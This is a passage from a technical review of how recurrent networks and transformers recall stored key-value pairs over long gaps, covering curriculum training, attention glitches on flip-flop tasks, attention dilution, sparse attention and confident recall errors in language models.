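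This last model was tested on gaps well beyond those in its training, which reached only about 40 tokens. Its accuracy at 64 tokens matched its accuracy at zero, and at 160 tokens, four times its longest trained gap, it was still well above chance. The better 8-billion-parameter model also recalled beyond its trained gap and at twice the trained number of pairs, with accuracies from 0.49 to 0.99 at gaps of up to 224 tokens. These are single runs, but they show that a recurrent model can learn to store pairs over longer gaps than it was trained on.

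Boesch and colleagues tracked NLL on recall questions during training and saw it drop sharply when recall appeared. They report only accuracy for the longer gaps, so the curriculum may extend the range of correct recall but still leave the model overconfident beyond that range.

### Checking that answers depend on the pairing

Boesch and Wee use the rebinding control to rule out models that remember the values but not their keys. They give every key a new value and count how often the model still answers with the old one.

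Suppose A 4 B 3 C 6 is rearranged to A 3 B 6 C 4, so the correct answer to the cue B changes from 3 to 6. A model that has stored the pairing answers 6, so its score against the old answers falls to about chance. If the model ignores the pairing, the rearrangement doesn't change its score.

For the Gated DeltaNet with 32 pairs, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.037, about the same as a blind guess (0.038). One-layer attention models scored between 0.11 and 0.17, well above a blind guess, but they scored the same against the old answers after the rearrangement, so none of that accuracy came from the pairing.

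As a second control, Boesch and colleagues ask about a key that the sequence never stored, which shows what a model produces when there is nothing to recall. Before the curriculum, their converted models gave much the same answers for stored keys as for absent ones.

Both controls are applied to the model's answers, but they would work equally well on its probabilities. If a model is as confident about an absent key as about a pair stored long before the query, its confidence does not show whether the memory contains the pair.

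### Decay as a rival explanation

Sridhar and Johansen (2026) argue in *Echo* that stored pairs decay, so each has an effective horizon past which it is too weak to read. They call the resulting collapse the memory cliff and attribute it to the recurrence itself, not to limited capacity. In the earlier worked example, with a loss of 1% per step, the horizon was about 298 steps.

The explanations differ in what they predict:

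| Cause of failure | Accuracy as the gap grows | Effect of training on varied gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Decay fixed by the architecture | High up to the horizon, then falling | None |
| Decay that the model learns | High up to the horizon, then falling | Moves the horizon if the model learns to decay more slowly |
| Interference that the model never learned to prevent | At chance at every gap | Can restore recall with the same architecture |

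Boesch and Wee argue that their results fit only the last row, because accuracy was equally low at every length and training alone repaired it. The repair is the stronger evidence, because accuracy could also be at chance at every length if the horizon were shorter than the shortest gap they tested. But their models learn how fast to decay, so the curriculum may have worked partly by slowing the decay. They do not report the decay factors before and after the curriculum.

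Training can make a memory last longer. In *Naju*, Lim and Yoon's model must have moved its keep gate closer to one to pass its test. *Beyond Episodic AI* (2026) describes a recurrent model trained on distances of 1, 2, 4 and then 8 cycles between storing and asking. Its memory lasted longer after each stage, and after every stage but the first it lasted well beyond the training distance, though it still decayed eventually. Like state passing, this method changes the training conditions but not the architecture.

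### How Echo reads without decay

Echo keeps most of its Mamba-2 layers and adds a few layers of what Sridhar and Johansen call spectral Koopman attention. These layers keep running sums that do not decay:

C = Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ and G = Σᵢ kᵢkᵢᵀ + εI

C is the plain outer-product memory. G records how much the keys overlap, and the small constant ε ensures that it has an inverse. Leaving out a further filter, the read is

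o = CG⁻¹q

This is the solution to a ridge regression that predicts values from keys. Multiplying by G⁻¹ corrects for overlap between keys. For example, suppose the memory holds two keys of length one whose dot product is 0.5. Reading C with the first key returns v₁ + 0.5v₂, which includes half of the wrong value. The corrected read returns v₁ almost exactly.

The filter keeps more of a pattern in the keys the more that pattern persists from one token to the next. It keeps 81% of a pattern with a persistence of 0.9 and 9% of one with a persistence of 0.3.

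Sridhar and Johansen call the sums an exact summary of the past, which is true for the regression, but not necessarily every pair can be recovered from them. Once the memory contains more keys than each key vector has entries (24 in their smaller models), the regression has to trade accuracy on some pairs for accuracy on others. Some of their experiments also admitted only informative tokens to the sums, which partly filtered out distractors in advance. Removing this selection made little difference in the one short task where they tried it.

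### What happens at gaps of 4,096

Sridhar and Johansen trained models with about 50 million parameters on recall with 4 to 32 pairs and gaps of 64 to 4,096 tokens. In every combination, Mamba-2 scored about 3% (chance) alone and 100% with the new layers, including with 32 pairs at a gap of 4,096 tokens.

They trained and tested a separate model for each combination, so this too tests learning across a gap, not recall across longer gaps than in training. The flat result for Mamba-2 also doesn't fit the decay account well, since that account predicts better recall at 64 tokens than at 4,096. It looks more like the failure that Boesch and Wee found. Another result in the paper supports this reading. A recurrent model with only 1.1 million parameters, trained on two related recall tasks, averaged 55% on this kind of recall, which it had not been trained on. The two tests may differ in difficulty,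 but the small model's partial success makes it unlikely that the larger one was structurally unable to recall anything.

A different experiment does test recall beyond the training length. Models trained on 64-token sequences had to find one stored fact in longer sequences. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Length | Recurrent only | With attention | With Echo's layers |
|---|---|---|---|
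| 64 (trained) | 88.6 | 88.5 | 94.5 |
| 256 | 75.8 | 92.9 | 93.3 |
| 512 | 66.9 | 78.1 | 95.6 |
| 1,024 | 37.3 | 64.8 | 86.4 |
| 2,048 | 2.0 | 42.5 | 81.2 |
| 4,096 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 65.1 |

The recurrent model's accuracy fell gradually and then collapsed, as the decay account predicts. But the model with attention also fell to 5%, and stored information does not decay in attention layers. Half of the layers in each mixed model are recurrent, so decay there could have contributed. Unfamiliar lengths could also have lowered accuracy, as they did in the language models of the previous section. The experiment shows that Echo's layers help at long range, but not that decay caused the other models to fail.

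The two accounts may explain different failures. Accuracy at chance on every trained gap suggests that the model never learned to protect its pairs. A decline that begins past the trained gaps suggests that what the model learned stops working over longer gaps, whether because the pairs decay, interference accumulates or the read no longer fits the state. Confident wrong recall is more likely in the second case, but Sridhar and Johansen report only accuracy at these lengths.

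### Whether failed models still hold the pair

A model can answer wrongly because the stored pair is gone from its state, or because the pair is still there and the read fails to recover it. Aquino-Michaels (2026), in *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory*, looked for stored pairs directly in the memory matrix of a 78,000-parameter mLSTM, a recurrent building block of xLSTM. The model read sequences of 512 tokens, and 80% of the tokens were noise. Training runs either stayed near 3% accuracy or, after a long plateau, jumped to 90% or more.

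To decode a pair, Aquino-Michaels multiplied the key vector from when the pair was stored by the memory matrix from when the question was asked, then trained a linear decoder to predict the value from the result and scored it on sequences it had not seen. The control was the same procedure with the key of a different pair. Some models had been trained with an altered read, which evens out the strength of different directions in the memory matrix.

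| Models | Model's own accuracy | Decoded with the right key | Decoded with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 failed, standard read | about 3–14% | 52.3% | 5.2% |
| 7 failed, altered read | about 3% | 52.3% | 4.8% |
| 3 successful, standard read | 93.3% | 88.4% | 5.0% |
| 9 successful, altered read | 97.1% | 98.3% | 5.0% |

The decoder found the right value for about half of the pairs in models that answered almost no questions correctly. The control rules out that it was just picking a common value or any value from the sequence. The models may store more information than the decoder found, since it did slightly worse than the successful standard models themselves.

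However, the decoder had the advantage of receiving the exact key from the moment of storage, while the model had to form a query from the cue. Aquino-Michaels tried giving models the stored key as their query, but this lowered the accuracy of successful models to between 19% and 40%. The substitution therefore cannot show whether a failed model would recover with a better query.

The training results also suggest that the problem lies in the read. Changing the write to a delta rule kept the memory matrix in better condition, but the model solved the task in 2 of 16 runs, against 3 of 16 for the standard model. With the altered read, it solved the task in 9. The standard model's successes also rose from 3 to 11 when the learning rate was lowered more slowly over the same number of steps. When the altered read was added after training to 12 models that had failed, none of them solved the task,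 so its benefit came from helping the model to learn.

*Beyond State Capacity* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for Mamba, that the failure is in storage. Its experiments used lists of names and professions, with linear probes to predict the target profession from the state after later entries. The probes worked better, and from earlier layers, on the flagged version of the lists, where the model also recalled more accurately. A weaker trace in the state is good evidence for a storage problem, but it doesn't rule out a reading problem as well.

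Failed probes are weaker evidence than successful ones. In *Constant-Memory Recall*, linear probes could not closely reconstruct the values from the raw state of a model that recalled them almost perfectly. The state must have held the values, because erasing the first layer's state before the question cut accuracy to at most 3.4%. Erasing the second layer's state left accuracy above 99%.

None of these studies used a decoder to look for stored values in a model that recalls correctly at its trained gaps but fails at longer ones. The Gated DeltaNet runs of Goo and colleagues would suit this test, since they were accurate at a gap of 384 and often wrong at 1,536. If a decoder trained at 384 still found the values at 1,536, the fault would lie in how the network reads its memory. Checking whether the wrong answers were confident would again require the output probabilities.

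### Whether "retrieval" is the right word

*Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic objection. It argues that test-time training layers do not store pairs and then retrieve them, although they appear to. The memory in these layers is a small network that keeps learning as it reads. Each pair is a training example, with the key as input and the value as target, and the query then goes through the updated network.

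In one trained model, queries and keys had clearly different distributions. The small network had learned from the keys, so its output for a query need not resemble any stored value. Replacing each query with the same token's key hardly changed performance, with perplexity going from 16.43 to 16.18 in a language model and accuracy from 79.3% to 79.2% in an image classifier.

The description of the small network as storing pairs also had problems. More learning steps per pair made the small network fit the pairs better but made the whole model worse. Liu and colleagues retrained models with the updates reversed, so that the small network moved away from the correct values. Perplexity was then 16.19 and image accuracy was 79.6%.

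They explain this by rewriting the layer as linear attention, which multiplies a transformed query by a sum of outer products. Reversing the updates only changes the sign of the values, and the rest of the model can learn to compensate. Queries and keys also don't need to be similar, because each passes through its own learned transformation.

The objection is sound against the idea that such a layer works by matching a query to the most similar key, but it is weaker against the claim that recurrent models recall pairs. Linear attention is itself the simplest associative memory, and Liu and colleagues tested language modeling, image classification and the synthesis of new camera views, not associative recall. Average perplexity could easily hide a loss of recall. In the rebinding control, the answers of Boesch and Wee's models changed with the pairing, so "retrieval" correctly describes their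 behavior, whatever the mechanism.

In Aquino-Michaels's experiments, the successful models recalled nearly all values, but they did worse when the stored key replaced their own query, so the query was not just a copy of the key. Recall depended on a learned relation between the query, the state and the later layers, and that relation could fail at a longer gap even if the stored pair were intact.

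## Transformers that must remember one bit over long gaps

Attention keeps every stored pair intact, unlike a recurrent state, but transformers can still fail to recall even a single bit over a long gap. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with thousands of small models. Newer designs have since almost solved the paper's task, but the ways attention failed on it still matter for long inputs.

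### Write, ignore and read

A flip-flop is an electronic circuit that stores one bit. In flip-flop language modeling, a string consists of instructions, each followed by a 0 or a 1. The write instruction, w, stores the bit after it and replaces the old one. The bit after the ignore instruction, i, does not matter. After the read instruction, r, the model must output the stored bit. For example:

w 0 i 1 w 1 i 0 i 0 r

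The first write stores 0, the second replaces it with 1, and the ignored bits change nothing, so the correct output is 1. A model that returns either the most recent bit or the first bit written answers 0. The model only ever has to remember one bit at a time, and chance accuracy is 0.5.

Every string has 512 tokens, or 256 instructions with their bits, and starts with a write and ends with a read. In training, 80% of the other instructions are ignores, 10% are writes and 10% are reads, so the last write is typically about 10 instructions back. In the sparse test, 98% are ignores and 1% are writes. The last write would be 100 instructions back on average in an endless string, but the 256-instruction limit lowers the average to about 72. Earlier reads also show the stored bit, so the nearest copy is often closer than the last write.

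Long gaps can occur in training, but they are rare. The probabilities imply that only about 70 of the 4 million reads in a training run come more than 100 instructions after the last write, compared with about a quarter of the reads in the sparse test. The sparse test keeps string length constant, unlike many tests of long gaps. A dense test with only 10% ignores covers short gaps and frequent overwriting.

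### Scattered errors in transformers, none in the LSTM

Liu and colleagues trained their main model, a transformer with six layers and 19 million parameters, 500 times with different random seeds. They also tried 64 combinations of depth, width and number of attention heads. Apart from a few runs that had not converged, the transformers made no errors on 26,508 reads in new strings of the same type as those in training.

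The Transformers answered most of the 353,875 reads in the sparse test correctly but made some errors. The number of errors varied greatly with the random seed for either the initial weights or the order of the training data, and even between checkpoints of one run whose accuracy on ordinary strings no longer changed. The errors did not cluster at one gap, and they also occurred in the dense test. Liu and colleagues call these errors attention glitches.

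Attending only to the most recent tokens would not explain these errors. A model that did so would be right only by chance whenever the last write was further back, but the transformers were usually right at long gaps. Such a model would also not be expected to fail on dense strings.

An LSTM, a much older type of recurrent network, made no errors on either test in any of 100 runs. It had one layer and 133,000 parameters, and trained for a twentieth as many steps as the transformers. This is consistent with the failures of recurrent models at four times their trained gap, because those models had to hold many pairs and read longer sequences. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that recurrent models may fail at extremely long gaps.

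They also translated the task into English for existing language models, from GPT-2 to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. "Alice turns the light on" is a write instruction, "Bob eats a banana" is an ignore instruction, and the model has to predict whether the light is on. Larger models tended to do better, but accuracy fell for all of them as the text grew longer.

All these results count wrong answers. The study does not report the probabilities the models assigned to those answers, so it is unknown whether the models were confident when they erred.

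### What reduced the errors

Liu and colleagues trained more than 10,000 transformers in search of a remedy.

| Remedy | Effect |
|---|---|
| Training on a mixture of ordinary, sparse and dense strings | By far the largest reduction, with no errors at all in 6 of 25 runs |
| More data of the original type, or more training steps | Much smaller reduction on sparse strings, but more errors on dense ones |
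| Different network size | No consistent trend |
| Dropping half of the token embeddings' entries at random | About 100 times fewer errors on sparse strings |
| Attention sharpening | About 10 times fewer errors, but not zero |
| Fixed instead of learned position encodings | Fewer errors on dense strings, no clear benefit on sparse ones |

Attention sharpening adds a penalty to the training loss when a head spreads its weight over many tokens, for example one proportional to the entropy of the weights. The best models combined sharpening with dropout and a suitable position encoding but still made errors.

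Mixed training data worked for the transformers, much as Boesch and Wee found that varied gaps restored recall in recurrent models. Its success also shows that the transformers could represent a solution. Liu and colleagues prove that two layers with one attention head each are enough. The first layer links each instruction to its bit, and the second finds the last write.

### Attention that spreads too thinly

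Under softmax, every additional token takes some weight from the others. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, no token among n can receive more than

w ≤ e^δ / (e^δ + n − 1)

The maximum occurs when one token has the highest score and all the others have the lowest. Liu and colleagues derive this bound from the size of the network's weights. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) proves that δ cannot exceed a fixed limit in any ordinary transformer with a finite set of possible input vectors. Every attention weight must then approach zero as the input grows, an effect called attention dilution.

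The speed depends heavily on δ. On a program file of about 4,000 tokens, Veličković and colleagues measured an average δ of 5.7 across the attention heads of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. The largest value was 14.8. Putting both into the formula gives these limits:

| Tokens | Highest possible weight, δ = 5.7 | Highest possible weight, δ = 14.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.37 | 0.9998 |
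| 4,096 | 0.07 | 0.998 |
| 32,768 | 0.009 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 0.73 |

An average head cannot focus on one token in 4,096, while the sharpest could still focus on one in a million.

Dilution does not always cause errors. Chi, Fan and Rudnicky (2023), in *Attention Alignment and Flexible Positional Embeddings Improve Transformer Length Extrapolation*, measured it in Google's language model Flan-T5-XL on two tasks. One asks for the first topic of a long conversation, and the other asks for the value of a given key in a list with one key-value pair per line. When the input grew from 512 to 15,000 tokens, the average top attention weight fell from 0.28 to 0.12 on the topic task and from 0.27 to 0.11 on the line task. Despite this similar dilution, at the longest inputs the model got 100% of the topics right but only 26% of the lines. Sharpening attention after training, by lowering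 the softmax temperature, raised accuracy on the lines to 62%. Lines resemble one another more than topics do, which may be why they needed sharper attention.

In the flip-flop tests, dilution is an unlikely main cause of the errors on sparse strings, because the strings are no longer than in training. Only the mix of instructions changes. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) gives the total share of attention that a symbol receives in a one-layer transformer:

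γᵢ = Cᵢ e^(αᵢ) / Σⱼ Cⱼ e^(αⱼ)

Here Cᵢ is how often symbol i occurs and αᵢ is its score. If a write scores 5.7 more than an ignore, and reads are left out, the writes' total share of the attention falls modestly, from 97% in a typical training string to 81% in a typical sparse one.

The loss of signal may not reach the output. Liu and colleagues point out that the layer can learn to discard the ignored tokens' contribution, so that only the writes affect the result, and a later normalisation then restores the result's size. They consider dilution more plausible as a cause of errors on dense strings, where many writes compete.

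### Attention that settles on the wrong token

*Contextual Position Encoding* (Golovneva, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a derivation that better explains why a long gap harms recall. To find the last write, a head has to score writes above other tokens, and later writes above earlier ones. Suppose a token's score rises by Δ if it is a write. The score also has to rise by at least some amount m for every step towards the present, because two writes can be adjacent. The most recent token therefore has a positional advantage of at least i·m over a write i steps back. Once i exceeds Δ/m, the most recent token scores higher than the write, even if that token is an ignore.

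Suppose Δ is 22 and m is 0.22 per instruction. Two writes 10 instructions apart, a typical distance in training, receive attention in a ratio of 9 to 1, which is sharp enough. But the limit Δ/m is 100 instructions, which training strings almost never reach and sparse strings often exceed.

A smaller m would extend the range but make neighbouring writes harder to tell apart. Even with m at 0.22, the head fails on a string that begins w 1 w 1 w 1 w 0 r. If the last write has a weight of 1, the three before it have weights of 0.80, 0.64 and 0.52, so the outdated 1 receives almost twice as much attention as the correct 0. A single setting of m can cause errors on both sparse and dense strings, and changing it to reduce errors on one kind increases them on the other. Liu and colleagues saw a similar trade-off across their models, though a real transformer can use several heads and layers to reduce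 it.

They also prove a stricter result (Proposition 4) for a one-layer transformer that receives each token's position as a plain number. When a token at position i attends to one at position j, the score contains a term c·i·j, where c depends on the learned weights. In a string of length T whose only write is at the start, this term adds c·T² to the final token's score for itself but only c·T to its score for the write. If c is positive, the final token outscores the write once the string is long enough. If c is negative, an early write eventually outscores a later one. The model can be correct at every length only if c is exactly zero, which training is unlikely to achieve.

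Even a tiny c can shift attention away from the write in a long string. Suppose c is 0.00001 and a write at the start has a score advantage of 10. The write receives 91% of the final token's attention in a string of 500 tokens, 54% at 700 and 1% at 1,000. The rest goes mainly to the latest tokens, which contain nothing useful.

Liu and colleagues observed this drift in a model trained on strings of 500 tokens. They gave it a string with 800 empty instructions after the last write. The model attended to the correct write at first, but its attention moved away further along the string, and by the end it attended only to recent empty instructions.

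Sharpening helps against dilution but not against wrong selection, because it increases the lead of the highest-scoring token whether or not that token is the right one. Some of the sharpened models put nearly all their attention on an outdated write near the start of the string. Veličković and colleagues similarly warn against setting the softmax temperature to zero in a trained model, which would give the top-scoring token all the attention. Sharp attention requires large network weights, which encourage overfitting and so make the wrong token more likely to score highest on unfamiliar inputs.

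Unfamiliar content can make a transformer attend to the wrong item even when the gap is unchanged. In *SSA*, Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to judge whether every number in a list was positive. The training numbers were rarely far from zero. When a test list included the number 70, almost all the attention went to it, and the model ignored the negative numbers elsewhere in the list. Longer lists of numbers like those in training did not cause this problem.

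### Sharp attention and confident answers

When Liu and colleagues write that a model "confidently" attends to the wrong position, they mean that the attention weight there is high. Confidence in the answer is a different quantity, which the later layers compute from the result of the read. Each can be high without the other:

| Attention | What the later layers receive | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
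| Sharp, on the last write | The correct bit | Confident and correct |
| Sharp, on an outdated write | An old bit, in the same form as a correct one | Confident, and wrong whenever the bit has changed |
| Sharp, on an ignored token | No information about the stored bit | Unpredictable |
| Spread over many writes of the correct bit | The correct bit | Confident and correct |
| Spread over writes of both bits | A mixture | Unsure, or confident if a later layer amplifies a small difference |

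The failure in the second row is the clearest way for a transformer to recall the wrong bit confidently. An outdated bit looks the same as a current one when the model reads it, so the model should be as confident as usual. With random bits, the old value equals the new one half the time, so only half of these failures lower accuracy.

The third row is harder to predict. If every read during training included a write, the later layers never learned how to handle a read without one, so their confidence could be high or low.

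The fourth row describes a legitimate solution, in which the model attends equally to every write that stored the correct bit. This requires earlier layers to have already computed which bit is correct. Liu and colleagues also found models that gave the right answer while their largest attention weight was on an irrelevant token. That token's value vector was small, so the correct token still contributed most to the read. Attention maps therefore can't replace measuring the output probabilities.

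### Why averages hide rare errors

With two possible values, the uniform baseline is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A wrong answer given with 0.999 confidence has an NLL of 6.9 nats, ten times as much. But if such errors are rare, accuracy and mean NLL both still look excellent. The table assumes a model that gives every answer with 0.999 confidence.

| Share of errors | Accuracy | Mean NLL | NLL if confidence matched accuracy |
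|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 1% | 99% | 0.070 | 0.056 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.692 | 0.325 |
| 40% | 60% | 2.764 | 0.673 |

If a model gives every answer with a confidence of 0.999, its mean negative log-likelihood (NLL) exceeds the uniform baseline only when about one answer in ten is wrong. When 1% of answers are wrong, that confidence understates the risk of error tenfold, but it raises the mean NLL by only 0.014 nats compared with a calibrated confidence of 0.99.

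In the first row, the model is perfectly calibrated even though each of its errors has a confidence of 0.999, because a calibrated model with that confidence is wrong once in a thousand answers. Rare glitches alone are therefore not evidence of miscalibration unless they concentrate at long gaps.

Detecting this requires enough reads at each gap. Hardly any of the 26,508 reads in the ordinary test have a gap of more than 100 instructions, so a model could get all of those wrong without visibly lowering its average accuracy. Liu and colleagues therefore made the sparse test large. They count any accuracy below 100% as a failure because a larger computation may rely on many such one-bit memories.

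### Position encodings that depend on the content

Two later studies repeated the flip-flop test with new position encodings. Golovneva and colleagues propose counting only certain tokens when measuring distance. A gate between 0 and 1 sets how much each token adds to the count. If the gate is 1 for writes and 0 for everything else, the last write is always at position 1, however many ignores follow it.

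*PaTH Attention* (2025) instead lets the tokens in between change how well a key matches the query. The score becomes

kⱼᵀ (Hⱼ₊₁ · … · Hᵢ) qᵢ, with Hₜ = I − βₜwₜwₜᵀ

where I is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged, and βₜ and wₜ depend on token t. With β = 0, a token has no effect on the match. With β = 1 and w of length one, it removes everything that lies in the direction w. A model could solve the flip-flop task by learning β = 0 for ignores and letting each write remove the direction in which older writes match the query. The match with the last write would then stay equally strong at any gap.

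The table gives the percentage of wrong answers. Rotary encoding, which is standard in current language models, rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends only on position. The Forgetting Transformer reduces the weight of older tokens by an amount that depends on the tokens in between.

| Study | Position method | Ordinary strings | More ignores than in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golovneva and colleagues, 4 layers | Absolute | 6.8 | 21.7 |
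| | Rotary | 1.8 | 20.3 |
| | Contextual | 0.0 | 4.9 |
| *PaTH Attention*, 1 layer | Rotary | 6.9 | 40.3 |
| | Forgetting Transformer | 8.3 | 36.3 |
| | PaTH | 0 | 0.0001 |

In a task with two values, a model that guessed on about four fifths of the reads would have an error rate of 40.3%. If it gave both values a probability of 0.5 on those reads, its NLL would be about 0.56 nats. If it gave every answer with a confidence of 0.999, its NLL would be about 2.8 nats. Neither study reports confidence, so either could be true.

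These networks are much smaller than those of Liu and colleagues, which explains why some fail even on ordinary strings. Having only one layer is especially limiting, because linking instructions to their bits normally takes a separate layer. PaTH includes a short convolution over neighbouring tokens, which may have helped it do this linking without a separate layer. The contextual encoding was less reliable than it appears in the table, since Golovneva and colleagues found that its results on unfamiliar strings got worse with some network sizes.

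Position encodings matter in language models as well. *PaTH Attention* compares models with 760 million parameters, trained on texts of 4,096 tokens. On the RULER benchmark, the score of the model with rotary encoding fell from 35.7 at 4,000 tokens to 1.3 at 8,000, while PaTH's fell from 44.6 to 34.8. Both models were trained on the same data, so the encoding must account for most of the difference.

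Recalling one pair among many is a different task from tracking the latest value. In a test that asks for an entry from a long phone book, PaTH scored 20.8% at 4,000 tokens and 0% at 8,000, where it did no better than rotary encoding. Combined with the Forgetting Transformer's gates, it scored 93.8% and 66.6% at those lengths. A longer phone book also has more entries, so the memory load increases along with the gap.

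### Attention with exact zeros

Sparse attention deals with dilution more directly, by giving most tokens a weight of exactly zero. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, replace softmax with a function called entmax:

wᵢ = max(0, (a − 1)zᵢ − τ)^(1/(a − 1))

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, a is a constant above 1 that controls sparsity, and τ is the threshold at which the weights add up to one. If a = 2, the matching token scores 2 and every other token scores 0, then τ is 1 and the matching token receives all the weight, however many other tokens there are. Under softmax, the same match would receive 7% of the weight among 100 tokens, and less as more tokens are added.

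Exact zeros alone did not solve recall over long inputs. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on 64-token sequences from an associative recall task in which each key and value consists of several tokens. The table shows percent accuracy on longer sequences.

| Attention | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens | 65,536 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.5 | 80.2 | 3.0 |
| Only the 32 highest scores | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
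| Softmax, scaled with length | 99.6 | 90.6 | 26.7 |
| Entmax | 99.2 | 66.8 | 9.3 |
| Entmax with learned scaling | 99.7 | 99.0 | 95.3 |

Ordinary entmax did worse than softmax at 16,384 tokens. In longer inputs, the highest and lowest scores tend to be further apart, so entmax with a fixed temperature concentrates on too few tokens. The best version learns to rescale the scores as the input grows. This version also helped in a 420-million-parameter language model trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. At 16,000 tokens, that model found 97.4% of the facts in a simple needle task, compared with 0.8% for softmax. On a harder version of the task at 8,000 tokens, it found only 25.4%.

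All the models in the table use the same mixture of position encodings, which partly explains why even softmax did well at 16 times the training length. Half of the heads have no position encoding and can match a key at any distance. The other half use ALiBi, which lowers a token's score in proportion to its distance. Under softmax, a distant token still gets a small weight, but under entmax, an ALiBi head cannot read a stored pair beyond a certain distance. Rotary encoding can make a head miss tokens in the middle of the range while still reading those on either side.

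*Depth-Staggered Fibonacci Spacing for Sparse Attention* (2026) fixes in advance which distances each layer can attend to, and reports that such patterns work on longer texts where full attention fails. It measures perplexity on ordinary text rather than recall, so it does not show whether the model can still retrieve a particular stored value. Its results also come from a single random seed.

Sparse attention does not always fix wrong selection either. Entmax did not consistently improve results on Naim and colleagues' number tasks, where the unfamiliar number had the highest score. If an irrelevant token scores far enough above the right one, entmax gives the right one a weight of zero, and later layers receive nothing from it. The weights still add up to one, so the result can look just like a successful read. Vasylenko and colleagues report accuracy and perplexity but not confidence on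 the recall questions, so it is still unknown whether sparse attention's errors are more confident than softmax's.

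## Language models that answer confidently when the memory is missing or damaged

The studies in this section measure confidence or refusal directly, but most of them vary something other than the gap between storing and asking. They help explain why a language model can stay confident without a reliable memory, but not how recall declines as that gap grows. Only the first study reports output probabilities. The others record whether a model answers or refuses, which is different because a model can answer while giving its answer a low probability.

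The small recurrent networks in earlier sections had to output one of V values, so they could not refuse to answer. A language model can write that the text does not mention the fact. If the text does mention it, this response is still a recall failure and lowers accuracy as much as a wrong value, but it warns the user.

### Codes stored in a model's weights

In *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026) taught the language model Qwen2.5-3B 1,600 invented entities, each with a random five-digit code. They trained only small add-on matrices called adapters, which they could switch off or confine to one part of the network. The entity acts as the key and the code as the value, but the pairs are stored in the model's weights, not in a recurrent state or a list of past tokens, so the experiment has no gap between storing and asking.

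In the main experiments, training used 53 wordings of the question. With adapters in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, the model recalled every code in the test, even when the question was worded in new ways. The researchers then put a different code for the same entity into the prompt. The model's first digit matched the trained code in about 77% of cases, but by the fifth digit accuracy was near chance. Entropy stayed flat over the five digits, so it could not be used to detect that the later ones were less reliable. After this training the model could no longer copy a full code from a prompt, so it had not simply switched to the code in the prompt.

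The model also made confident errors about entities it had never learned. It refused to give codes for these entities without adapters, but gave five-digit codes once the adapters were added. The table shows averages for each kind of question, and its last column is a distance that the next subsection explains. If all ten digits were equally likely, the entropy would be 3.32 bits.

| Question | Accuracy | Entropy (bits) | Margin |
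|---|---|---|---|
| Learned entity, trained wording | 100% | 0.00 | 22 |
| Learned entity, new wording | 100% | 0.00 | 35 |
| Learned entity, conflicting code in the prompt | 32% | 0.11 | 102 |
| Unknown entity | 0% | 0.38 | 133 |
| Unknown entity, code in the prompt | 0% | 0.49 | 150 |

If the 32% refers to whole codes, it cannot come from the same trials as the digit-by-digit result, because a whole code cannot be right more often than its last digit.

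Adapters in the value projections, the part of attention that determines what each token passes on, gave the most extreme result. The model had no information about the codes of unknown entities, yet it answered confidently, with an entropy of only 0.17 bits, and the correct first digit typically ranked below 1,000th among all tokens. A token ranked that low has a probability of at most 1/1,000, so its NLL is at least 6.9 nats. Spreading probability evenly over the nine possible first digits would give an NLL of only 2.2 nats.

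Random noise had a different effect. When Liang and colleagues added noise to the input vectors, the model made no errors at a noise level of 0.5% but got almost every code wrong at 2%. Entropy rose along with the errors. Confidence therefore depends on the kind of damage as well as on whether the memory still works.

### The attractor account and the geometric margin

A transformer's hidden state is a list of numbers (2,048 in this model) that each layer adjusts. Liang and colleagues propose that learning a fact shapes the weights so that questions about it, however worded, lead to nearly the same hidden state. They call the surrounding region an attractor basin, by analogy with a valley where a ball rolls to the bottom from any side. Text in the prompt can push the state elsewhere, but only while that text is present.

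On this account, a conflicting prompt pulls the state away from the right basin, and an unknown entity has no basin. In either case, the output layer produces a confident answer if one token's score is far enough above the rest. It does not compare the hidden state with those of learned facts, so an unfamiliar state can produce as large a gap in scores as a familiar one. Normalisation after the read can have a similar effect in a recurrent model.

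The geometric margin measures what the output layer ignores. For each learned entity i, the researchers average the final hidden states over several wordings to get a centre mᵢ. The margin of a new question x with hidden state h(x) is the distance to the nearest centre:

δ(x) = minᵢ ‖h(x) − mᵢ‖

Learned entities in their trained wording all had margins below 32, and unknown ones all had margins above 104, so any threshold in between separates them perfectly. Entropy also separated them well on average, with an AUROC (the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer looks more reliable than a randomly chosen wrong one) of 0.981. But about 13% of the invented codes had near-zero entropy, like correct ones. Catching every invented code by its entropy would have required refusing 99.5% of the correct answers.

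The margin was much less useful when the prompt contained a conflicting code. Its AUROC was below 0.75, because in 96% of these cases the nearest centre was the entity's own. The hidden state started near the right fact, and the errors arose as the model wrote the later digits. The margin also failed when training used only one wording. With 1,600 entities and adapters in the feed-forward layers, its AUROC was 0.434, slightly worse than chance.

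Liang and colleagues also tested the margin on 196 questions about capitals, languages and continents, using the original model without adapters, and again report perfect separation. This test is partly circular. They computed the centres only from the 149 questions that the model answered correctly, then measured how far those same questions were from the centres. Correct answers were therefore close to a centre almost by construction, and wrong answers had no centres of their own. Centres computed from the capital questions alone failed on the other questions, with an AUROC of 0.171 for languages, 0.528 for continents and 0.476 for TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

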